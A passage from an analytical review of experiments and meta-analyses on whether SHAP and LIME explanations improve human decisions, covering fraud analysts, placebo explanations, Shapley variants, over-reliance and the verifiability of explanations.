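| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

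The researchers selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, which means random guessing would give 50% accuracy. With the score, the analysts worked faster, but their accuracy fell to barely above 50%. Adding explanations seems to have restored most of the lost accuracy.

Jesus and colleagues report, however, that none of the improvements over the score alone was statistically significant. They had designed the explanation stage to detect differences of 15 points, and the gain with SHAP was 8.7. A rough calculation from the sample sizes puts the true gain between zero and about 18 points, which is too wide a range to tell whether SHAP helped.

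The follow-up paper misreports this result when it says that Jesus and colleagues "attributed a statistically significant accuracy increase to the explainable ML methods". The significant change was a fall in accuracy, from 62.0% to 51.0%, when the analysts first saw the score (p = 0.08, against a threshold of 0.10). Neither experiment found a significant gain in accuracy over the score alone, but someone who reads only the later paper could easily conclude that the first found a benefit from explanations and the second overturned it.

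The high share of fraud also affects how the accuracy figures compare. Only about 15% of the payments these analysts normally review are fraudulent, so it makes sense to approve most of them. The analysts also approved most payments in the experiment, and so missed most of the fraud. If they had caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of legitimate payments in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, 80% with LIME and 79% with SHAP. They would then have been slightly more accurate with the explanations than with the data alone, instead of slightly less. Jesus and colleagues' finding that analysts decided best from the data alone therefore depends partly on the share of fraud the researchers chose for the sample.

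The analysts liked LIME least, at least for speed. Across all its explanations, LIME included only 34 of the 111 available inputs, while SHAP included 89. One input appeared in almost 90% of LIME's explanations. An analyst learns little from seeing the same reason on nearly every payment, even if it is true of the model each time.

### A second experiment closer to the real job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, had the same three analysts review new payments from the same retailer, with 500 payments in each arm. This time, as in the analysts' normal work, about 15% of the payments were fraudulent, and the analysts could escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague.

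The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main measure because accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. They used percent dollar regret instead, which is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. It depends on the size of each payment and the kind of mistake.

If an analyst approves a legitimate payment of $100, the retailer earns the $100 and, the researchers assume, can expect another $300 from the same customer in future. If the analyst declines it, the customer may pay another way. The researchers assume a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business, so this mistake costs $80 on average. Declining a fraudulent payment costs nothing, but approving one of $100 costs $300, because the retailer has to refund the card's owner, loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.

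Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100 each, three of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would be worth 17 × $400, or $6,800. If the analyst approves two of the frauds and declines two legitimate payments, the mistakes cost $600 and $160. The regret is $760 out of $6,800, or 11.2%.

An analyst who approved all 20 payments without looking would be right 85% of the time and have a regret of 13.2%. No arm of the experiment reached 85% accuracy, so judged by accuracy alone, approving every payment would be better than having analysts review them.

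In the results below, the average times include a 600-second penalty for each escalation, to represent the senior colleague's work. The last column subtracts that penalty, using the published escalation rates, to estimate how long the three analysts themselves took.

| What the analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Accuracy | Average time | Time without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 44 s |
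| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 38 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 48 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 49 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 42 s |
| Data, score and random explanation | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 49 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 53 s |

The score had lowered accuracy in the first experiment, but this time it raised accuracy by almost six points (p = 0.03). Regret hardly changed. With the score, the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments but caught about the same share of the fraud, and a missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as mistakenly declining a legitimate payment of the same size. LIME had both the highest accuracy in the table and the worst regret.

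Adding a real explanation to the score made no significant difference to regret, accuracy or the rate of escalation, but analysts took about 16 seconds longer per payment with SHAP (p = 0.01) and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). LIME added about six seconds, and the paper reports no significant slowdown for it. Six of SHAP's 16 seconds come from the penalty for escalating, because analysts escalated 3.2% of payments with SHAP and 2.2% with the score alone. The other ten were presumably spent reading and thinking about six more lines on the screen.

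The two experiments' results differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest when they call their conclusion drastically different from that of the earlier work. When the first experiment's results are adjusted to 15% fraud, accuracy with the data alone, with LIME and with SHAP is within about three percentage points of the second experiment's figures. Only the score-only arm differs by more, with accuracy of about 72% in the first experiment after adjustment and 82% in the second. Analysts in that arm caught 25% of the fraud in the first experiment and 49% in the second.

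The analysts may have learned to use the score better, or the payments may have been easier. Either way, explanations seemed to offset the harm from the score only because of the result in one arm of 200 payments, and that impression disappeared when the researchers repeated the arm with 500.

### Placebo explanations for professionals

The last two rows of the table give the results for placebo explanations. In one arm, the analysts saw randomly chosen inputs. In the other, they saw details with no sensible bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address. Regret and accuracy were about the same as with the real explanations. If the real explanations had helped by telling the analysts something useful about the payment, the placebos should have done worse.

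The analysts recognised that the placebo explanations were worthless. They were less confident in their decisions with the placebos than with the real explanations, and they rated the information on the screen as worse than when they had no explanation, even though the data and the score were still there. In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, by contrast, random highlights had made lay participants more willing to follow the model. Seeing the placebos did not make the analysts' decisions worse.

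The three analysts' confidence was a poor guide to how well they decided. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. Real explanations raised that share by more than another ten percentage points (p < 0.001) but did not improve regret.

The order of the arms makes some of these comparisons less certain. All three analysts saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. Anything that changes over weeks of reviewing, such as practice or boredom, could look like an effect of the explanations. Confidence, for example, rose as the experiment went on, but it fell when the placebos were introduced, so growing familiarity can't fully explain the rise.

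The slowdown is harder to attribute to the order, because people usually get faster with practice, and the analysts got slower when the explanations appeared. But SHAP came first, so the analysts may have spent some of the extra time getting used to the new part of the screen.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also found that the analysts were slower with SHAP than with random explanations (p = 0.08), and suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the end. The times without the escalation penalty do not support this. Without it, the analysts spent about as long on a payment with a random explanation as with SHAP, and slightly longer with an irrelevant one. SHAP was slower than the random explanations because analysts escalated more often with it, which added to the penalty.

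### Simulated analysts

Experiments with professionals are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for a way to screen explanation methods first. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, replaced the analysts with machine learning models. Each simulated user was a model that learned to spot fraud from 1,000 past payments. It received the same information as the analysts, which was the transaction data, the score and, in most versions, one kind of explanation. Martin and colleagues then tested it on 500 payments. For each kind of explanation, these were the payments the analysts had reviewed.

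The simulated user's regret was 9.7% without explanations, 8.1% with SHAP, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter and 10.3% with LIME. The margins of error overlap widely, so no explanation clearly helped. Martin and colleagues regard this as agreement with the human experiment and as early evidence that simulations can identify promising explanations in advance. The evidence is weak because two imprecise experiments can both fail to find a difference even if the simulation is a poor predictor of human results. The simulated users also predicted the analysts' decisions on individual payments no better than the retailer's fraud score did.

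In the SHAP arm, the analysts approved 50 payments that the simulated user flagged as fraud, and 30% of these turned out to be fraudulent, compared with 9% of the payments that both approved. So the screen contained signs of fraud that the analysts missed or did not act on. The signs may have been in the transaction data, which the simulated user also had, but the SHAP chart did not lead the analysts to them.

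Martin and colleagues also removed the 112 fields of transaction data, leaving the simulated user with only the score and the six inputs in the explanation. Regret stayed almost the same with TreeInterpreter (7.2%), rose slightly with SHAP (9.7%), and rose significantly with LIME (15.2%). This suggests that attributions could be used to give analysts less to read, though that still needs to be tested in an experiment. When asked which fields matter for a legitimate payment, the analysts rated nearly all of them as similarly important, so they might not accept a screen with only six.

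### What three analysts can establish

Because there were only three analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues randomly assigned payments, rather than analysts, to the arms. With 500 payments in each arm, the result is unlikely to be due to one arm getting harder cases, but it could be due to an unusual set of analysts. The researchers checked for this with a regression that allowed for some analysts being slower than others, and SHAP still added about 16 seconds. The regression accounts for differences among these three analysts, but it can't show how SHAP would affect others, who might read the charts much better or worse.

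This hardly matters for the retailer. The three were all the analysts available for this work, so the experiment comes close to testing whether the retailer's own team would do better with SHAP on the screen. For anyone else, the two experiments are closer to a detailed case study of one team than to a survey of fraud analysts. Because the same people took part in both, the second is not an independent check on the first.

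Even for this team, the results do not rule out effects that a business would care about. Martin and colleagues recalculated the analysts' regret with 90% margins of error, which gave ranges of 6.8% to 11.2% for the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. These ranges are compatible with SHAP lowering regret by around two percentage points or raising it by around three. The evidence that explanations slowed the analysts down is stronger than the evidence that they did not affect decision quality.

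The experiment also gave the analysts no feedback on how their decisions turned out, which they normally get in their jobs and use to adjust. In interviews afterwards, they asked to see how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions, which might help them learn when an explanation deserves attention. They also wanted the explanations to direct them to the relevant parts of the screen, which is close to what Martin and colleagues had in mind.

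### Eight kinds of Shapley value

SHAP values depend on what replaces an input when the method treats it as absent. The most recent experiment in this line, by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, had more participants than the earlier ones and, unlike them, tested whether the choice of replacement matters to the person reading the chart. It compared eight versions with a control condition that had no explanation. Thirty-seven participants made 3,735 reviews in total, on data about maternal health, credit, home loans, income and payment fraud. Only five of the 37 were professional fraud analysts, although the paper's summary emphasises the professionals. Many of the others knew machine learning well, and 25 had used Shapley values before.

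Each participant saw several versions without knowing which was which. The versions appeared in random order, which avoids the problem of the fixed sequence. For each case, participants decided whether it was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

No version reliably improved accuracy. Depending on the version, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds with no explanation. Each estimate is rough. For the best version, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7, so someone who is normally right 75% of the time could be right 71% to 84% of the time. But the eight estimates fall on both sides of 1 and average slightly below it, so a general benefit from Shapley charts looks unlikely.

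Confidence was another matter. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half:

| Version | How it fills in absent inputs | Odds of higher confidence | Odds of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Values that fit the known inputs | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | Values from altered cases with a different prediction | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Mean baseline | The average of each input | 1.49 | 1.05 |
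| Marginal | Values drawn from the whole dataset | 1.11 | 0.76 |

If people would have been strongly confident in 40% of their decisions without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 1.5 would raise that to 50%. The marginal version, which KernelSHAP usually computes, had no clear effect on confidence. A finding that "SHAP makes people more confident" may therefore depend on which SHAP values the software produced.

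To produce explanations quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate each kind of Shapley value. On average, the approximation correctly identified the most important input 63% of the time for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one, compared with 80% or more for the others. These two versions were among the three that raised confidence most, but their charts were the least accurate at showing the Shapley values they were meant to show, and participants had no way to see this.

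Participants rated the version of the chart that fills in each absent input independently as the clearest, but it did not significantly raise their confidence. The version that concentrated its scores on the fewest inputs was among those they found confusing, although designers often assume that such charts are easier to read.

### Does higher confidence mean automation bias?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations carry a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They infer this because confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same, but the conclusion goes further than those results support.

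Automation bias concerns what people do when the model is wrong, but the paper does not report how often participants followed wrong predictions, with or without an explanation. Over-reliance could have increased even though accuracy did not change, if participants also followed more of the correct predictions, as happened with LIME highlights on beer reviews. It is equally possible that participants made the same decisions as before but felt more confident in them. They may even have been too hesitant to begin with, in which case some extra confidence would be an improvement.

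Other results in the paper are relevant but don't settle the question. The further the model's score was from the truth, the less likely participants were to decide correctly. They may have been following the score, but cases that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. Participants were also less confident when the model was uncertain or wrong, which does not suggest blind acceptance.

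The study of three fraud analysts partly tests whether confidence changes behaviour. If explanations had made the analysts too sure of themselves, they should have sent fewer doubtful payments to a senior colleague. Their confidence rose with real explanations, but they escalated 2.6% to 3.2% of payments, slightly more than the 2.2% they escalated with the score alone. This covers only one team and one kind of behaviour, and confident people might be less careful in ways that an escalation rate doesn't capture, such as checking fewer fields before they decide.

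The risk that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe is plausible and could be tested with their data. They have published data on each review, including the model's prediction and the participant's decision. They do not compare how often people agreed with the model when it was wrong, with each kind of explanation and with none.

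## The average effect on accuracy across studies

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a difference of one percentage point in accuracy. A meta-analysis can estimate an average effect that small by combining the results of many experiments. Two research teams have used this method to estimate how adding an explanation to a prediction affects accuracy. In the larger analysis, the estimated average gain is about one percentage point, and probably less. Both analyses cover many kinds of explanation, so most of their evidence on SHAP and LIME is indirect.

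### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

The experiments used different tasks, and their participants' scores varied by different amounts. To put the results on one scale, researchers convert each into a standardized mean difference:

$$d=\frac{\text{average with explanation}-\text{average with prediction only}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

A standardized mean difference of 0.09 is 0.09 of a standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, about two thirds of people score within 10 points of the average, and the difference is 0.9 of a point. A person who judges 50 cases would get about half a case more right. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation would do better than 54% of the people who saw only the prediction, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

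Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) made the first attempt to pool these experiments, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Their data show that converting results to standardized differences can make similar gains look very different. In an experiment on insulin doses, explanations based on similar cases raised average accuracy from 65% to 73%, a standardized difference of 1.36. In another, on the fat content of meals, explanations raised it from 68% to 74%, a standardized difference of 0.50. The standardized difference was larger in the insulin experiment because people's scores varied much less.

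The next step is to average the differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The weight of each comparison is

$$w=\frac{1}{v+\tau^2}$$

where *v* is the uncertainty due to chance, which shrinks as the groups grow, and τ² is an estimate of how much the true effect varies from study to study. In Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, the SHAP comparison by Zhang and colleagues, with nine people in each group, had 4.5% of the total weight. Alufaisan and colleagues' comparison on incomes, with 50 in each group, had 11.9%. Chance alone would have given the larger comparison nearly six times the weight of the smaller one. The τ² term reduces this to less than three times, because when true effects differ, even a very large study reveals only the effect in its own setting.

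### From nine articles to 27

Schemmer and colleagues found nine suitable articles. Compared with no help, an AI prediction with an explanation raised accuracy by 0.59 standard deviations. Compared with the prediction alone, the gain was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so they could not detect any benefit from the explanation itself. They estimated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74. If the standard deviation were 10 points, that would range from a loss of about six points to a gain of about seven.

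This estimate provides almost no evidence about SHAP or LIME. Only one of its 11 comparisons with a prediction-only arm involved SHAP, and none involved LIME highlights. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, so they could not use Bansal and colleagues' comparison of LIME with a baseline that showed the prediction and its confidence.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, analyzes 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI), three times as many as the earlier analysis. The articles report 33 studies, all with tasks where each answer was either right or wrong. Haag rejected 82 other articles because they had no suitable comparison group and so could not measure what an explanation adds.

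A prediction with an explanation raised accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), and by 0.09 compared with the prediction alone (0.01 to 0.16, based on 7,706 participants). With a standard deviation of 10 points, these gains are 5.2 and 0.9 points. Quoting the larger figure as the benefit of explanations would overstate it almost sixfold. A single experiment would need nearly 2,000 people in each group to detect the smaller gain reliably.

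An earlier version of the analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), included 14 papers and gave the same estimate of 0.09, but its interval ran from −0.01 to 0.18. The result became statistically significant because the added studies made the estimate more precise, not because the estimated benefit grew.

Removing any single result from the 2026 analysis leaves the average between 0.08 and 0.10. The results vary more than chance would explain. About half of the variation seems to reflect real differences between studies, but this share falls to 15% when Haag removes the five most extreme results. That could mean most experiments show a similar small gain and a few unusual ones do not. The evidence for this is weak, though, because removing the results furthest from the average usually makes the rest look more alike.

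### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag rated each study with a standard checklist of features that could distort the result of a randomised trial. Some papers did not explain how they assigned participants to groups. Others excluded participants after assigning them, or left more than a tenth of participants out of the analysis.

Such exclusions can make explanations appear to improve accuracy when they don't. If researchers drop everyone who fails a quiz about the explanations, the explanation group loses its less careful members, while the prediction-only group keeps everyone because it has no explanations to be quizzed about.

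The table shows the gain over prediction only, in standard deviations.

| | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias (17 studies) | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns (12 studies) | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias (4 studies) | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

A few of the counted studies compared explanations only with no help. The three risk groups differ by more than chance would easily produce (p = 0.02). In the low-risk studies, the gain is about half a percentage point and not significant (p = 0.38). Haag concludes that the overall figure of 0.09 probably overstates the benefit.

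The low-risk studies are the best guide to the average effect. Their results are consistent with no benefit and, with a standard deviation of 10 points, make an average gain of more than about 1.4 points unlikely. Whether the overall average is statistically significant matters less, because leaving out the four high-risk studies raises the p-value from 0.02 to 0.06 but lowers the estimate only from 0.09 to 0.07 standard deviations, a difference of 0.2 points.

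It is less certain that the gain rises steadily with the risk of bias. Haag calls the figure for studies with some concerns significant (p = 0.02), although its published interval includes zero. In the 2024 version, that group had an effect of −0.02, below the 0.07 for low-risk studies. The high-risk group's gain stood out in both versions, but the group has few studies, and they may also have used tasks where explanations help more. Haag also rated studies more leniently than the checklist prescribes, counting a study as low-risk if its only fault was having no analysis plan published in advance, because such plans are uncommon in this field.

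### Feature attributions compared with other explanations

Feature attributions, the group that includes SHAP and LIME, raised accuracy by 0.11 compared with showing only the AI's prediction (0.02 to 0.19). Explanations based on similar cases had an effect of 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27). Counterfactuals, which Haag grouped with if-then rules such as Anchors, had an effect of −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21).

The three kinds of explanation do not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49), although only the result for attributions is statistically significant. The intervals for the other two are wide enough to include a larger benefit than the 0.11 for attributions. The ranking has also changed as studies accumulated. In the 2024 version, attributions came last with 0.06, behind counterfactuals with 0.17 and similar cases with 0.18. Haag does not report the figure for attributions in low-risk studies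 alone, so the 0.11 may be too high for the same reason as the overall average.

Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, so the same chart could help with one decision and distract in another. This would explain why no kind of explanation is consistently best, but the meta-analysis did not measure how well each explanation suited its task.

### How much of this evidence concerns SHAP and LIME

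Haag mentions SHAP or LIME in describing only five of the 27 articles, not counting the Anchors experiments. Other articles may also have used these methods, but many of the attributions were heatmaps on photographs or words highlighted by other methods.

In one of the five, an experiment on furniture prices, LIME significantly improved accuracy over no help and SHAP did not. The experiment had no prediction-only arm, so neither result shows what the explanation added to a prediction. Another, by Ma and colleagues, tested SHAP, LIME and two other attribution methods on predictions about reoffending and credit. Explanations increased trust, but their effect on accuracy depended on the method. In a third, by Bauer and colleagues, people decided whether to invest in borrowers. Showing them LIME scores sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions and perform worse than people who saw only the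 prediction.

The other two are the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Their effects can be roughly calculated from the averages and standard deviations listed by Schemmer and colleagues. LIME highlights for the predicted answer had an effect of about −0.18 on beer reviews and 0.23 on book reviews, compared with showing the prediction and its confidence. The SHAP chart had an effect of −0.49 compared with showing the prediction alone, but with only nine people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from −1.43 to 0.45. The average of the three results, weighted by their precision, is close to zero, but it is too uncertain to distinguish no effect from the 0.09 that Haag found for explanations in general.

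### What the average leaves out

Some of Haag's prediction-only arms showed the model's confidence and others did not, so the 0.09 combines the effect of adding an explanation to a bare prediction with the effect of adding one to a prediction shown with its confidence. The second effect may well be smaller, since a good confidence score already helps people decide when to doubt the model. Designers of systems that display confidence therefore can't assume that adding an explanation will bring even this average gain.

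Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what they learn in one can affect how they do in the next. This is a reasonable precaution, but it removed 47 articles and ruled out some of the most informative work on SHAP. Haag's average excludes the experiments with fraud analysts and Weerts and colleagues' equivalence test, although the test's result fits that average.

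Two other choices Haag made may have made explanations look better. From a study of offensive tweets, Haag included the results for the models of high and medium accuracy but left out those for the least accurate model, which people had the least to gain from following. Haag also left out placebo explanations, which two of the studies tested. As a result, we can't tell from the average how much of the gain comes from the explanations' content and how much from people being more willing to follow a model that seems to explain its predictions.

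Haag pooled only accuracy, so the most important omission is over-reliance. Suppose a model is right on 80% of cases in a yes-or-no task. If an explanation makes people follow 3 percentage points more of the correct predictions and 7 points more of the wrong ones, their accuracy rises by 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7, or one point. That is about the average gain Haag found, yet people would catch fewer of the model's mistakes. These figures are invented, but LIME highlights on beer reviews changed people's behaviour in the same direction.

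Schemmer and colleagues did not pool results on reliance either, but they looked for such results in the nine articles. Several reported that explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice. Only one, the experiment on the fat content of meals, reported that an explanation helped people tell good advice from bad. Its explanations showed similar cases, so the result is not evidence for SHAP or LIME.

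### Other reviews from 2025 and 2026

None of the other recent reviews gives a separate figure for SHAP or LIME, or a pooled estimate of over-reliance. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* (2025) covers 229 papers, and its preliminary results describe how researchers measure reliance, often using a measure called weight of advice.

Some reviews count positive results instead of averaging them, which can give a much more favourable impression. In Ud Din and colleagues' review of medical imaging, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions (68%) reported better diagnostic performance. A count treats a gain of two points the same as a gain of twenty, and it can include gains that come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. One of the positive results was a rise in accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations based on similar cases.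 Another was a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% when doctors received AI assistance that included an explanation, and some or all of that gain may have come from the AI's diagnosis.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on people working with generative AI and combine their results. People gained more from the AI's help when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The apparent conflict with Haag may not be real, because the analysis compared people using AI with people working alone, and the studies with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They also excluded simple predictive models, the kind that SHAP and LIME usually explain, so the result is at best indirect evidence about those methods.

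In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, comparing the person and model together with whichever was better alone. With explanations but no feedback on whether decisions were right, the team did worse by 0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

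Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn when to trust an explained prediction. This is plausible, but only 24 of the 370 results in the analysis came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. Comparing those results with the better of the person or model alone also does not show what the explanation contributed. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, for example, people who received feedback outperformed both the model and unaided people, whether or not they saw LIME highlights. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not.

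## Why the explanations seldom reveal a wrong prediction

In most experiments so far, SHAP and LIME scores have not exposed wrong predictions, though designers add them partly in the hope that people will recognize a wrong prediction by the bad reasons behind it. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations: the scores describe the model and not the outcome, they don't let people verify an answer, checking them can take more effort than it seems worth, and people judge them by beliefs that may be wrong.

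### Two wrong loan predictions

A SHAP or LIME score shows how far an input moved the model's output, whether or not that output is right. Two invented loan applications show when this matters. A lender's model estimates each applicant's probability of default and recommends rejection if it is above 20%. Each SHAP value is the number of percentage points that an input adds to or subtracts from the model's average estimate.

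| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 15% | 15% |
| Income | +38 | −5 |
| Size of loan | +6 | +4 |
| Repayment history | −9 | −4 |
| Years in current job | −4 | −3 |
| Estimated probability of default | 46% | 7% |
| Recommendation | Reject | Approve |
| What the applicant would do | Repay | Default |

The first applicant earns $62,000, but a clerk typed $6,200. The model's prediction is reasonable for the typed figure, and the chart correctly shows that figure's effect. A loan officer who sees the long bar beside "$6,200" may find the income odd for someone with a steady job and ask for a payslip. The chart helps her decide what to check, but only the payslip reveals the mistake, because an applicant who really earned $6,200 would have the same bar.

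The second applicant's employer is about to close, and the application form has no field for that. Every score is correct and looks normal, and the applicant's years in the job count in his favour. A more exact attribution method would not help, because it can only divide the prediction among the inputs the model has. An officer who had read about the closure in the local paper could overrule the model without the chart.

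Some predictions turn out wrong even though nobody overlooked anything. If the estimate of 7% is accurate, seven of every 100 applicants like the second one will default. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical borrowers with the same details and the same recommendation, one of whom repays while the other doesn't. Their SHAP charts would also be the same, so no reader could use them to tell which borrower would repay.

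Fok and Weld conclude that the usual definition of over-reliance is unfair because it includes following good advice that happened to turn out badly. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the model could be expected to do better than the person. Under that definition, some of the reliance in experiments on loans and reoffending might no longer count as over-reliance. The change would matter less for the beer and book reviews, where the text usually contained the answer.

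### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person and a model together outperform either one alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer. In their main example, a model outputs that a maze has a route to the exit and highlights the route. Finding a route can take a long search, but following the highlighted one takes seconds. Many hard puzzles in computer science are also slow to solve but quick to check.

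Someone who can verify answers benefits even from a poor model. In another of their examples, a person classifies images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time. The model is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let her recognise exactly when. She accepts those answers and works out the rest herself, which gives an accuracy of

$$0.10+0.90\times0.80=0.82$$

Highlighted text sometimes lets a person check whether a prediction is right. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying that he was born in Ulm is enough to check the answer. LIME highlights on reviews look the same but usually don't allow this check. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects, for example, doesn't show that the review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

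SHAP and LIME can still expose an obvious flaw, as when a lung cancer model relies on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why the explanations seldom improve decisions. When a model is wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, the explanation gives no sign of the error. A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who then rejects the answer makes a mistake. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the problem herself.

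Their evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the prediction in five cases, and in all five the person and model together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, including Bansal and colleagues' two kinds of task, and in those three people did just as well with predictions and confidence scores alone. None of the five cases that allowed verification involved SHAP or LIME. Four used written rationales and one used highlighted routes through mazes.

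The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. The five successes also came from mazes and questions with definite answers, so the tasks differed as well as the explanations. This fits Fok and Weld's view that most decisions are hard to verify whatever the explanation.

They also argue that for a single decision, being able to check the answer matters more than having an accurate account of the model. If so, replacing LIME with exact Shapley values would do little to help people catch mistakes. The comparison of eight Shapley variants fits this argument, since none reliably improved accuracy.

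### The effort of checking

People may also skip a check they could have made. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

$$p\times q\times B > C$$

where *p* is the probability that the prediction is wrong, *q* the probability that a check would reveal this and lead to the right answer, *B* the benefit of being right and *C* the cost of the effort. Suppose a model is wrong on one case in five, a careful check catches half of its mistakes, and a correct answer earns ten cents. Checking is then worth one cent per case on average, and many people would reasonably not bother. An explanation that exposed nearly every mistake would almost double that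 value, and it would also reduce the effort if it were quick to read.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In the first, explanations made no difference to how much people over-relied on the AI in easy mazes. As the mazes became harder, people who saw explanations over-relied less than people who saw only predictions. The second and third experiments varied how hard the explanations were to understand, and the easier ones reduced over-reliance more.

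The last two experiments concerned the benefits. In the first, over-reliance fell when a correct answer paid more, which suggests that people don't accept a machine's advice out of fixed habit. In the second, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to follow.

This is good evidence that explanations *can* reduce over-reliance, but only indirect evidence about SHAP and LIME. A highlighted route is a proposed solution that anyone can check by seeing whether it runs through a wall. A SHAP chart lists influences on a prediction, so someone using it to check a loan prediction still has to judge the loan. In the inequality, the chart may raise *C* by adding things to read while leaving *q* about the same.

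The fraud analysts' results suggest that effort is only part of the problem, since they spent longer on payments with a SHAP chart but their decisions were not measurably better. Higher pay might make someone study a maze until she solves it, but it would not help her learn from the application form that the factory is closing, because the form does not include that information.

Forcing people to make more effort has drawbacks too. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which measures such as making people wait for the explanation reduced over-reliance, but also made people less willing to follow correct predictions.

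### Judging the reasons by intuition

People can judge a model's reasons only by comparing them with what they already believe about the task. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, listened to 26 people doing this. Half predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Most had experience with machine learning.

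Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with the model's predictions. Eight predictions came with LIME scores. Each of the other eight came with the two most similar cases from the training data, the model's predictions for them, and their true answers. The model was right on 62.5% of the cases. The participants' accuracy was as follows.

| | Alone | With prediction and LIME | With prediction and similar cases |
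|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Participants overrode the model for three reasons. Some had a strong feeling about the answer, such as one who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot. Some disagreed with the weight the model gave to an input. Others noticed a sign that the model was unreliable in that case.

The published counts show where LIME did worse than the similar cases. The table below gives the share of correct final answers for the two tasks combined.

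| | With LIME | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, person's first answer right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Model wrong, person's first answer wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Model right, person's first answer right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| Model right, person's first answer wrong | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |

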